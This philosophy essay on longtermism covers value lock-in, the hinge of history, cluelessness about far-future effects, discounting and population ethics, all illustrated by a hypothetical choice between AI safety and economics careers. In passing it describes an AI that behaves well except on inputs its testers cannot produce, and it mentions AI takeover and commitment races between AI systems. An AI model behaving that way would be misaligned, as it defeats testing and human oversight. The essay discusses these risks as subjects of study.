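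Copying has limits too. A majority vote corrects independent errors, but if the original AI misunderstands the constitution, every copy will too. Tests could also miss disloyalty. An AI might behave well except when it sees an input that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to have factored. The institution could supervise its systems more closely when such an unusual input appeared, or examine their internal workings for signs of bad intentions. Finnveden and his co-authors know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

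The longtermist argument doesn't require complete stability. In Tarsney's model, an effect that lasts about 7,400 years on average can be enough if humanity settles other stars. Occasional failures over millions of years therefore do little damage to the argument, but a collapse within a century or two would be much more serious.

Competition could cause such a collapse. The argument that an institution could defend itself indefinitely assumes that it already has uncontested economic and military power. An institution that banned new ideas to prevent drift could fall behind rivals that kept inventing. Centralisation also creates a weakness, since a single hack might cause trouble everywhere. Finnveden and his co-authors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats from inside the institution's territory. The balance between attack and defence has also shifted before, as it did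 when attackers found ways past castles and trenches.

People might also choose not to fix the future, or fix it and later undo that choice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that hardly anyone may want to build an institution they couldn't change themselves. They also allow that most people might reach similar moral views after enough reflection. In that case, early choices would matter little, because the future would turn out much the same whoever made them.

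MacAskill answers that people in power have often tried to entrench their beliefs. In the thirteenth century, a crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to lock in their beliefs, but the English one also shows how quickly a successor can reverse their efforts. MacAskill can reply that Elizabeth took over because Mary died, and that future rulers might not die, but this argument depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

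Another argument for eventual lock-in is that even a small yearly chance of entering a stable state adds up. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of lock-in is about 63 per cent after a thousand years, but only about 10 per cent after a century. This is a good reason to expect lock-in at some point, but a much weaker reason to think that people alive now will decide which state is locked in.

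The case for an early date relies on very fast progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. But some work is hard to accelerate. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill cited clinical trials, large physics experiments and studies of how childhood diet affects health in old age, which take decades however good the analysis is. He also acknowledged that the pace of technological change has been fairly stable over the past century, and that many superforecasters expect this to continue.

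If they are right, the technologies for lock-in might arrive over several generations, giving governments time to respond to each one. Slower progress makes unlimited lifespans and space settlement less likely this century, and makes a small lead less likely to become permanent domination. It doesn't remove the risk, since AI-enforced institutions require only AI at about human level.

### Whose values would last?

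In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2024) accept that values can lock in, but doubt that concern for the far future will. They argue that a value can lock in worldwide only if it first becomes a leading ideal everywhere. People care most about themselves, those close to them and the near future, so an ideal about strangers in distant centuries has little power to motivate them. Persson and Savulescu note that even MacAskill took a long time to accept this ideal. In their view, humanity's future won't be safe unless people become less partial, possibly through biological moral enhancement.

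Persson and Savulescu also see a difficulty in the milder aim of keeping options open. MacAskill has described a "lock-in paradox", in which society needs to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society has to allow intolerant views, and that the people who hold those views might win.

Their other argument is that it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people, but hardly anyone could save as many. A complex system such as a body or an ecosystem works only if many parts work together, so there are more ways to break it than to improve it. If that is also true of civilisation, mistakes or ordinary selfish aims could lead to terrible outcomes that nobody wanted.

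Lock-in could still happen, but these are reasons to expect a worse one. They could even make prevention more valuable, if a small number of people could delay or block the worst arrangements. But they are also reasons not to assume that whatever lasts will reflect the values of people who worry about the far future.

### Is now the decisive time?

Even if AI could one day fix the course of the future, it doesn't follow that people should act on that possibility now. MacAskill drew this distinction in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, separating strong longtermism from the "hinge of history hypothesis", the claim that people today live at the most influential time ever. Derek Parfit had asserted something like this hypothesis without arguing for it at length.

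*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines the influence of a time as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, an investment becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years, so a longtermist should spend today only if today's opportunities are unusually good. MacAskill thought they probably weren't good enough.

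The first is a base rate. If people settled a tenth of one per cent of the Milky Way's stars, each with a population like Earth's, there would be about 10²⁴ people still to come. Before looking at any evidence, the chance that someone alive now is among the million most influential would be one in 10¹⁸. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper uses a much smaller future, with 100 million people to come, to show how much evidence would be needed. Raising the chance of being the single most influential person from one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence about 3 million times as strong as a randomised trial that only just reaches statistical significance. The strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so about fifteen such trials would be enough.

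The second is a trend in influence. A wealthy, educated altruist in Europe in 1600 didn't know about most risks to humanity, couldn't have done much about them, and held moral views that most people now reject. If influence has increased since then because knowledge has grown, later generations should have more influence than this one.

MacAskill accepted some reasons to think the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, and its economy is growing at a rate it can't sustain for long. If it grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10¹⁹ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. A period of such fast growth is more likely than most to produce a technology that decides the future. He still didn't think these reasons outweighed the other two.

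Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a mistake in the base-rate argument. It assumes that a vast number of people will follow, but many people who think the present is decisive think so because humanity might end soon. Someone who is unsure how many people are to come should average the chance of being influential over all the possible totals, rather than calculate it from the average total. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and in that case the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in 7,700, then the overall chance is at least one in 77,000. That is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. Most of that chance comes from futures in which humanity ends soon, which people working to prevent extinction want to avoid.

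Mogensen also doubted the argument from the trend. People in the past shaped the values, knowledge and opportunities of everyone who came after them, so it is odd to call them less influential. They count as less influential only if much of what they achieved is treated as investment, and MacAskill doesn't make clear where direct spending ends and investment begins.

A donor only needs to know whether money or work would do more good now than at a later date it could realistically reach, not whether this is the most influential time in history.

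### Patience and the date of AGI

People who think the best opportunities lie ahead are called patient longtermists. Todd says they recommend researching which problems matter most, building a movement that will last, saving money for future longtermists, and gaining skills that make all of these easier. Most people combine this view with the more urgent one. Even committed patient longtermists would spend something on AI safety today, though much less than others would.

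The gain from saving money to spend later depends on when AGI arrives. Money saved at 5 per cent a year only about triples from 2026 to 2050, and grows by 28 per cent over five years. If a lock-in happens before anyone spends the money, waiting gains nothing.

MacAskill has since become much less sceptical that this is a decisive time. He told 80,000 Hours that he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In his informal comparison, people who reasoned from the details of a case had made better forecasts about Covid, solar power and AI than those who extended broad historical trends. He wished he had made the comparison more formally, and without a record of which predictions he counted, it is hard to know how much weight it deserves. He also argued that the coming years are special because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy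 to a large one, which can happen only once.

Forecasts from 2026 differ widely. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, and suggested that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks. As of July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it did arrive by then, which together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the disagreement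 may be about what counts as AGI.

Even the slower forecast makes AGI likely this century, so it does little to refute the claim that lock-in could happen within the lifetimes of people born today. It matters more for how soon donors should spend their money. A donor who expects AGI in 2032 has only a few years to spend it, while one who expects AGI in 2050 or later has time to build institutions and learn which work succeeds. Both dates fall within the ordinary working life of someone who graduates in 2026.

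An early date doesn't settle whether to spend now, either. MacAskill has recommended saving money for the intelligence explosion, presumably because better opportunities might appear once it begins. In August 2026, one commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* noted that MacAskill still wants donors to take the good opportunities available now, which he put at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The commenter thought this figure far too low, since American election campaigns alone could absorb much more. Another commenter quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that anyone expecting an explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) also question whether the same effort does more good if AGI comes early. If it could do more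 good when AGI comes late, a donor could reasonably prepare for a late arrival even while thinking it less likely.

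## Can anyone tell which actions make the far future better?

Adam could have a lasting influence on the far future without knowing whether it was good. If his research made an AI catastrophe more likely, a longer and more populous future would make the mistake worse. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't say, even in expectation, whether an action makes the far future better or worse. This is a more serious problem than ordinary uncertainty about what will happen, which expected value calculations already account for, because someone who is clueless has no good basis for choosing the probabilities.

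### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separates two versions of the problem and argues that only one is serious. Simple cluelessness affects even trivial actions, such as stopping a car to let someone cross the road, because they change who is born in later generations. Mogensen gives a more dramatic case in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019). According to the priest Max Tremmel, his predecessor as music director of Passau cathedral had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

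Greaves points out that the good and bad accidents almost certainly don't cancel out over time. If each accident is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total's average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of accidents. It is about 8 units after 100 accidents and about 80 after 10,000.

The expected effects do cancel, because for every story in which stopping the car leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which driving on does. If the two stories have the same probability, they don't affect which option has the higher expected value. This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than the other.

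The principle leads to contradictions if people apply it everywhere. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one in ten, because they can list ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle can fail for book covers and still hold for cases as symmetrical as a coin toss. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

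Complex cluelessness arises when there is no such symmetry. A choice between two options has this structure if:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first option would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are also some reasons to think that those of the second option would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

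Giving each side a probability of exactly one half does not solve the problem, because two inconclusive arguments of quite different kinds lack the symmetry that justifies even odds for a coin toss.

### How AI work could backfire

Greaves's example of the complex version is charity, but AI work is at least as good an example. Suppose Adam finds a way to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. That could prevent an accident, but it could also make the systems easier to sell, and the extra revenue could pay for more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them. Something similar has already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers who were worried about safety helped to develop it, and it also made chatbots much more useful as products.

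He might instead warn the public that AI could soon outperform people at most work. Governments might then take the danger seriously, while investors might conclude that the technology is worth a lot of money. If he worked on regulation, strict rules in one country could slow dangerous projects there. Those rules could also push developers towards countries with weaker ones, or other governments could copy the strict rules.

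These possibilities aren't balanced by equally plausible opposite ones. There is a specific reason to think that better instruction-following attracts customers, and no matching reason to think that failing to invent it would attract them. So Adam can't ignore these side effects the way he could ignore the effects of stopping his car. He has to judge how large they are, with little evidence.

### When no single probability is justified

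Adam could simply pick a single probability. Greaves explores the view that people in such cases should instead have imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief, such as 60 per cent confidence that it will rain. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities that includes all those the evidence supports equally well.

For example, take the figures on which Adam's AI career would save 400,000 lives and his economics career 10,000. Suppose the AI work could also backfire, so that 400,000 lives would be lost, and ignore any long-run effects of the economics work.

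| Chance that the AI work helps | Expected lives saved by the AI career | Expected lives saved by the economics career | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −40,000 | 10,000 | Economics |
| 50% | 0 | 10,000 | Economics |
| 55% | 40,000 | 10,000 | AI |
| 60% | 80,000 | 10,000 | AI |

If the evidence allows any chance from 45 to 60 per cent, the AI career is better on some of those probabilities and worse on others, so neither career ranks higher. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement in one, such as another 1,000 lives saved, would make it the better choice, but here the careers would still be unranked.

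A larger future doesn't make Adam's choice any clearer. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the AI work would save or lose 4 billion lives. It would be the better choice if its chance of helping were even slightly above 50 per cent, but at 45 per cent it would be a much worse choice than before. A narrower range of probabilities would help. If the evidence ruled out any chance below 52 per cent, the AI career would be better on every admissible probability, even if Adam's credence were still imprecise.

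Mogensen combines imprecise credences with a decision rule called maximality. This rule permits an option unless some other option has higher expected value on every probability function in the set that represents the agent's beliefs. He applies it to a choice that effective altruists consider easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on an average treat for a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a child's life for less by distributing bed nets.

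He argues that almost all of the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from their effects on the far future. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a reasonable set of probability assignments will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Under maximality, someone who cares only about doing the most good may therefore give to either.

Mogensen suspects that the same is true of work aimed directly at the far future, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims, and its results take too long to observe. If he is right, the long-term value thesis could be true and still give Adam no guidance. Almost everything at stake in Adam's choice would lie in the far future, and he would have no reason to think that one career is better for the far future than the other.

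Mogensen admits he can't prove that the set of probabilities has to be so wide, and says his argument rests largely on intuition. He is also inclined to think that effective altruists' usual conclusions are true. But he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain everyone is.

Maximality also has an odd consequence. Suppose Adam's credence in some claim ranges from 20 to 80 per cent. One bet pays him $15 if the claim is false and costs him $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees him $5, but maximality allows him to refuse each bet when it is offered. A more cautious rule avoids this by requiring the option with the best worst case, which in the table is economics. Mogensen objects that the rule would have people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were always correct.

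One can also reject imprecise credences. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that imprecise credences are as arbitrary as the precise numbers they replace. Adam would have to explain why his range stops at 45 per cent and not at 44. On Carr's alternative, people should be uncertain about what to believe, which leads back to a precise view. If Adam gave equal weight to every chance from 45 to 60 per cent, the average would be 52.5 per cent and the AI career would be worth 20,000 lives, twice the value of the economics career. But if his range were 40 to 60 per cent, the AI career would be worth nothing in expectation. This approach always gives an answer, though in a case like Adam's the answer can depend on choices he has no good way to make.

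Some people dislike unknown odds. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, many prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture. This dislike could be a reason to prefer bed nets, whose near-term effects are well measured. Greaves and MacAskill consider the preference irrational, but they also argue that altruists who have it should apply it to how the world turns out, not to the difference they make. Suppose someone will already win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. A second bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black also has unknown odds, but together the two bets guarantee $100. The size of the extinction risk is likewise very unclear already, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that work to reduce the risk makes its size less clear.

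### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The table assumes that Adam knows what could happen and is unsure only how likely it is. Greaves and MacAskill's medieval longtermists lacked even that knowledge, since the benefits of science had never occurred to them. People today may be missing something just as important, a problem known as unawareness.

Greaves and MacAskill think people can calculate expected value in much the same way even when they haven't thought of every possible outcome. Adam can add a catch-all state to his list, covering everything he hasn't thought of. Learning what those possibilities are might change his estimates, but so might learning more about the ones he already knows, and he can still choose rationally on the information he has. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that strong longtermism needs only a lower bound on the good people can do for the far future,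 so it doesn't matter if nobody has thought of the best options.

A catch-all state lets Adam write the problem down, but he still needs to estimate what his work would do in that state. Suppose he gives the state a 10 per cent probability and expects the work to do 100 units of good in all other cases. Unknown effects then outweigh the known ones only if they are harmful and more than nine times as large. Effects that large are unlikely in everyday life, but less unlikely in the far future, because thinking about new possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds has raised estimates of what is at stake by many powers of ten.

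DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem is bad enough to prevent any comparison. The series attracted enough attention to become the subject of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a later summary, reduces the argument to three premises:

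1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no reason to expect its value to be higher, lower or equal.
3. Everyone's understanding is that coarse for any two actions.

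It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action to another. The third premise covers possibilities that people have thought of as well as those they haven't. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, describes a huge range of worlds, some far worse than others. DiGiovanni also models an AI safety project and finds that it does good on some reasonable estimates and harm on others, with no principled way to choose between those estimates.

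A natural reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation if nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consideration should change a person's beliefs about those still undiscovered, so the unknown effects can't be assumed to cancel. Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, welcomed this because anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests several directions at once and doesn't show how to combine them. That is a fair answer to Rahman, but it shows only that assuming exact cancellation is unjustified. If the unknown effects are small compared with the known ones, a rough estimate is still enough to rank the options.

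*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* makes a different objection. Many questions are hard, but saying that nobody could form a reasonable judgement about them, however carefully they investigated, is a much stronger claim. This is a strong objection to the view that people are permanently clueless. DiGiovanni makes a more limited claim, that people are probably clueless about every comparison now but might not be if they had much better evidence and theories. Those may come too late to help Adam.

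### Is AI safety work more likely to help than harm?

Greaves and MacAskill make a similar reply to imprecise credences. They think that 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI safety would be an unreasonable single best guess. They also think, though less confidently, that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one that gives so low an estimate. This reply doesn't quite address the problem. The 0.001 figure assumes that the work has a very small benefit, whereas the AI career loses in the table because it might do harm. To meet that worry, they would need to show that the work helps on balance under every reasonable probability.

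They do say elsewhere that it would be "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". This is a plausible default, since people who set out to solve a problem generally make it better more often than worse. On a precise view, Adam needs only a small edge. In the table's example, a 51.25 per cent chance of helping would match the economics career, and with 10¹⁸ future lives almost any chance above 50 per cent would be enough.

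Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, argues that people have such an edge because their guesses on difficult geopolitical questions are better than chance, and judging which actions do good is a similar task. DiGiovanni trusts such intuitive judgements only where people understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. Forecasters find out within months or years whether they were right, but nobody has ever checked a guess about the total effects of AI safety work. The forecasters' record is some evidence that Adam's guess is better than chance, but weaker evidence that every reasonable estimate would agree with him about whether the total effects are good or bad.

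His prospects also depend on which project he chooses. A tool that detects deception in AI systems, and that no company could use to sell more of those systems, has fewer known ways to backfire than research that makes the systems more useful. Choosing the tool would narrow the range of reasonable estimates. Unknown risks would remain, but the case for the work would depend less on weighing large and opposite effects.

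### Research and other cautious options

Another response is to look for options that are good on every reasonable view. Research into what helps the far future is an obvious candidate. Suppose Adam, in the earlier example, could first find out for certain whether his AI work would help or backfire, and would become an economist if it would backfire. His expected result would be about 186,000 lives if the chance of helping is 45 per cent and 244,000 if it is 60 per cent. On every admissible probability, this is better than choosing either career without finding out first, so learning more can be clearly best even when the careers can't be ranked.

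Even if the research gave the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, its expected value would range from about 25,000 to 85,000 lives, and it would beat both careers at every point in the range. But if it were no better than chance, it would be worth −15,000 lives at the bottom of the range, which is worse than going straight into economics. The research therefore has to predict far-future effects better than chance, and DiGiovanni doubts that it can. It also has to finish in time, and its findings have to be harmless. A study of how AI systems might become dangerous, for example, could help somebody build a dangerous one.

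Greaves and MacAskill argue that, because of these options, their critics have to believe both that nothing people can do now will improve the far future and that almost certainly nobody will ever find anything that would. This argument works well against someone who thinks the effects of all known projects are negligible, but less well against someone who can't tell whether those effects are good or bad. That person can't tell whether the effects of saving money or passing on knowledge are good or bad either, since the people who inherit a fund might spend it on something harmful.

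DiGiovanni raises similar doubts about efforts to promote wisdom, cooperation or altruism, which many people regard as safe choices. One possible danger is a commitment race, in which rival AI systems each try to be the first to make binding threats. Elias Schmied, another commenter on the summary, doubted that such dangers could outweigh the apparent benefits. His reaction seems reasonable for anyone who thinks unusual possibilities deserve little weight, but it still depends on a judgement about how likely those dangers are.

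### Setting aside what nobody can assess

People could also ignore the effects they are clueless about and compare options by the rest. DiGiovanni thinks this arguably favours causes that help people in the near future, because their near-term benefits would be most of what was left to compare. But he doubts that there is a principled way to decide which effects belong together. If Adam ignored everything that happens after 2126, bed nets or development economics might look best. If he instead decided that he understands how a safety technique prevents a takeover but not how it affects investment, he could ignore only the effect on investment, and the AI career would look best.

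*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (Di Giovanni 2025) proposes a similar solution. Any such proposal needs a reason for drawing the line where it does, other than that doing so gives the desired answer.

### Does near-term charity escape the problem?

The standard estimate of the good that bed nets do, as Greaves describes it, counts only the benefit of preventing deaths among children under five. For someone who counts all consequences impartially, that doesn't settle whether bed nets make the world better overall. Saving those children also affects the size of the population, because they grow up and have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Studies disagree about whether the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign funding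 for health could also weaken the pressure on governments to fund it themselves.

The side effects of nets needn't be large to matter. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, a change in extinction risk of one in 4 quadrillion is worth as much as the 0.025 lives that $100 of nets saves. That change in risk is one four-thousandth of what Greaves and MacAskill expect from $100 of AI safety work. Nobody has evidence precise enough to show that the side effects of nets are smaller than that, or whether they raise or lower the risk.

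The same is true of Adam's work as an economist. Faster growth might make countries more willing to spend money on safety, or it might bring dangerous technology sooner. So cluelessness about the far future isn't enough to show that Adam should prefer economics to AI. A critic also has to argue that the long-run effects of economics fade, or that Adam should set aside effects he can't assess.

Near-term charity has the advantage that its immediate benefits are much better supported by evidence. This can matter even under imprecise credences, depending on the decision rule. Mogensen considers a rule that permits an option only if it is the best available under at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities. Make-A-Wish might fail this test, because for any particular worry about bed nets, such as overpopulation, there may be another charity that addresses the worry directly and does more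 good than either bed nets or Make-A-Wish.

Greaves notes that everyday decisions, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed, so perhaps altruists should be less troubled by having to choose somewhat arbitrarily. But someone choosing a job for ordinary reasons mainly cares about the next few decades and can learn from people who made similar choices, so their confidence is weak support for confidence about the next million years.

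A person who is clueless about total consequences can still have other reasons to act. DiGiovanni gives honesty and compassion as examples. Compassion might lead Adam to help poor people whose needs he can see, or to protect people alive today from an AI disaster, but he wouldn't be doing either for the sake of the far future.

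## Which moral and decision principles does the thesis need?

Even if Adam knew that AI safety work makes a catastrophe less likely, he would need moral principles to choose a career on that basis. The standard calculation relies on four: a life matters equally whenever someone lives it, the absence of happy people is a loss, benefits add up across people, and even a tiny probability counts in full. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the thesis can do without some of these principles. They call only the first "near-essential", but they also think the worry about tiny probabilities is one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

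### Discounting future welfare

A discount rate on welfare, which economists call a rate of pure time preference, makes a benefit count for less simply because it comes later. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts 37 per cent as much as the same benefit today, and a benefit 1,000 years from now counts one 21,000th as much.

The table applies four rates to the restricted estimate of 100 trillion lives over a million years. For comparison, bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100.

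| Yearly rate on welfare | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Value of the whole future, in lives today | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 trillion | 100 |
| 0.075% | 93% | 47% | 130 billion | 0.13 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 20 billion | 0.02 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | 10 billion | 0.01 |

The two options break even at about 0.4 per cent a year. A larger future doesn't add much value unless it arrives quickly. If humanity filled the Solar System 1,000 years from now, with 10¹⁹ lives per century, that future would still be worth about 500 trillion lives at a 1 per cent rate. If settlement took 3,000 years, the same future would be worth only about a million lives.

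Most moral philosophers reject any such rate because they think suffering matters equally whenever it happens. 80,000 Hours quotes an example of Parfit's in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. The child's wound is as painful as it would have been a century earlier. The rate also compounds, so its effects over long periods are extreme. A Roman official 2,000 years ago who discounted welfare at 1 per cent a year would have judged one death in his own time worse than 400 million deaths today.

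Discounting money is different. A dollar can earn interest, and an extra dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists often use a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate on money = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate on welfare, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If δ is zero, η is 1 and g is 2 per cent, the rate on money is 2 per cent. People a century from now would then be about seven times as rich as we are, so an extra $100 would do them about a seventh as much good as it would do us. Their wealth is a reason to spend less on making them richer, but it doesn't make their deaths matter less.

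Surveys have asked experts about both rates. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the economists they surveyed considered 2 per cent an acceptable rate for public projects. For welfare alone, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean 1.1 per cent, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. The philosophers' median rate for welfare was 0.075 per cent, though only 14 answered that question. All but one of those who gave a range for the public-project rate included 2 per cent.

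Even a discount rate of 0.075 per cent reduces AI safety's lead over nets from a factor of 4,000 to about five. But some experts include the chance of catastrophe in the rate, and one economist in the survey suggested 0.2 per cent for this reason. The chance of catastrophe is a reason to think future people may not exist, not that they matter less. The estimate of how long humanity will last should already allow for it, so counting it again in the discount rate would be a mistake.

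Two moral arguments for discounting deserve more weight. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, treating all generations equally would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. He also thought people may favour those closer to them, as parents favour their children. Both are better arguments against the claim that people must always maximise total value than for discounting. Adam can believe that a life in the year 4000 matters as much as one today without believing he must give up most of his income for it. Ordinary partiality also doesn't shrink by a fixed percentage every year. People born in 3000 and people born in 4000 are all strangers to Adam, and he has no reason to care thousands of times more about the earlier group.

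### Whether it matters that happy people exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is not in itself a loss. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not be worse for the trillions who would otherwise have lived later, because they would never exist. On this view, the number of future lives does not strengthen the case for preventing extinction.

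Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from asteroids in this respect. If AI systems take over, or a dictator uses them to make a regime permanent, a vast population may still exist. Either outcome would affect how well that population lives, and one can care about that without thinking that extra people make the world better.

The reply is complicated because different policies would lead to different people being born. Parfit's best-known example is a community that chooses to use up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, then much worse off for many more. But the people living in those later centuries would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them. This is the non-identity problem, and a strict person-affecting view implies that the depletion did no harm.

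Most people who discuss the case find that hard to accept. Beckstead uses the case to argue that the far future is important, without assuming that extra lives are good. If conserving resources matters, he says, then it matters about a hundred times as much when it improves the quality of life for a hundred times as many people. Someone who agrees can apply the same principle to trillions of people. He admits he has no argument that the principle holds for such large numbers, but he sees no good reason why it would fail.

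A person-affecting view can accommodate this by comparing populations rather than particular people. Suppose one future contains 100 billion people with a welfare level of 80 each, and another contains 120 billion different beings with a level of 30. A narrow version can't compare the two futures, because nobody exists in both. A wide version pairs each of the 100 billion with one of the 120 billion, counts a loss of 50 in every pair, and ignores the 20 billion left over. Avoiding the second future is therefore very important on the wide version.

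This saves the long-run case for AI safety only if the inhabitants of a bad future would have welfare. If a takeover left a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing, that would count the same as extinction on a person-affecting view. If the machines were conscious and very happy, their future might be no worse than a human one. On this view, then, Adam's work has large far-future benefits only in cases where many conscious beings will exist and AI safety changes how well they live. The same cases matter to a pessimist who thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness. The pessimist has no reason to want humanity to survive longer, but does have a reason to make any long future less bad.

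Many people who are drawn to person-affecting views accept an asymmetry about having children. They think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but pain, but that a couple who decide against having a happy child do nothing wrong to that child. Each judgement is plausible, but the two are hard to defend together. If existing can be worse for the miserable child than never existing, it is unclear why it can't be better for the happy one.

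The asymmetry also has the alarming implication that extinction could be better than survival even if only a small share of future lives were miserable. Suppose there will be 100 trillion future lives, and 1 per cent of them will be miserable. If miserable lives count against a future and happy ones add nothing to it, survival would bring a trillion bad lives and no compensating benefit. A defender can avoid this conclusion by saying that happy lives can offset miserable ones but add no value beyond that, though this makes the theory more complicated.

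Another problem is that if having no child is exactly as good as having a child with a welfare level of 50, and also exactly as good as having the same child with a level of 90, then the two levels must be equally good. But 90 is clearly better. Defenders can reply that having a happy child is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as having none. But if adding happy people makes two outcomes incomparable, a policy that harmed people alive today while creating extra happy people might not count as worse than doing nothing.

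The total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, avoids these problems. But it implies that 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at a welfare level of 1, would be better than 10 billion people with wonderful lives, at a level of 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Since each theory has at least one consequence that most people reject, it would be unreasonable for Adam to be certain of any of them.

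### From better outcomes to duties

A claim about which option is best doesn't by itself show what anyone has to do. Most people think some acts are wrong even when they produce the best result, and that people may spend part of their lives on their own projects. Greaves and MacAskill try to derive a duty without rejecting either belief:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition is involved, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, people ought to choose one of the best options.
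2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose one of the best options.

If strong longtermism is right about which options are best, people ought to choose options that do much more good in the far future than in the near future. The first premise of this argument is moderate. It requires only that lesser considerations give way when enough is at stake, so it is compatible with the views that parents may always save their own child and that torture is always wrong. Most people already think lesser considerations give way in wartime, when governments can require people to leave their families and risk their lives.

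The second premise is more doubtful. Greaves and MacAskill defend it chiefly for decisions where someone has already set aside money or time to help others. If Adam has decided to give $1,000 to charity, choosing one cause over another costs him nothing extra. They think career choice is similar, because changing jobs can involve sacrifices but usually not extreme ones. Yet a career takes up much of a person's waking life for decades. If Adam loved economics and would be miserable in a laboratory, taking a laboratory job would be more than a minor sacrifice.

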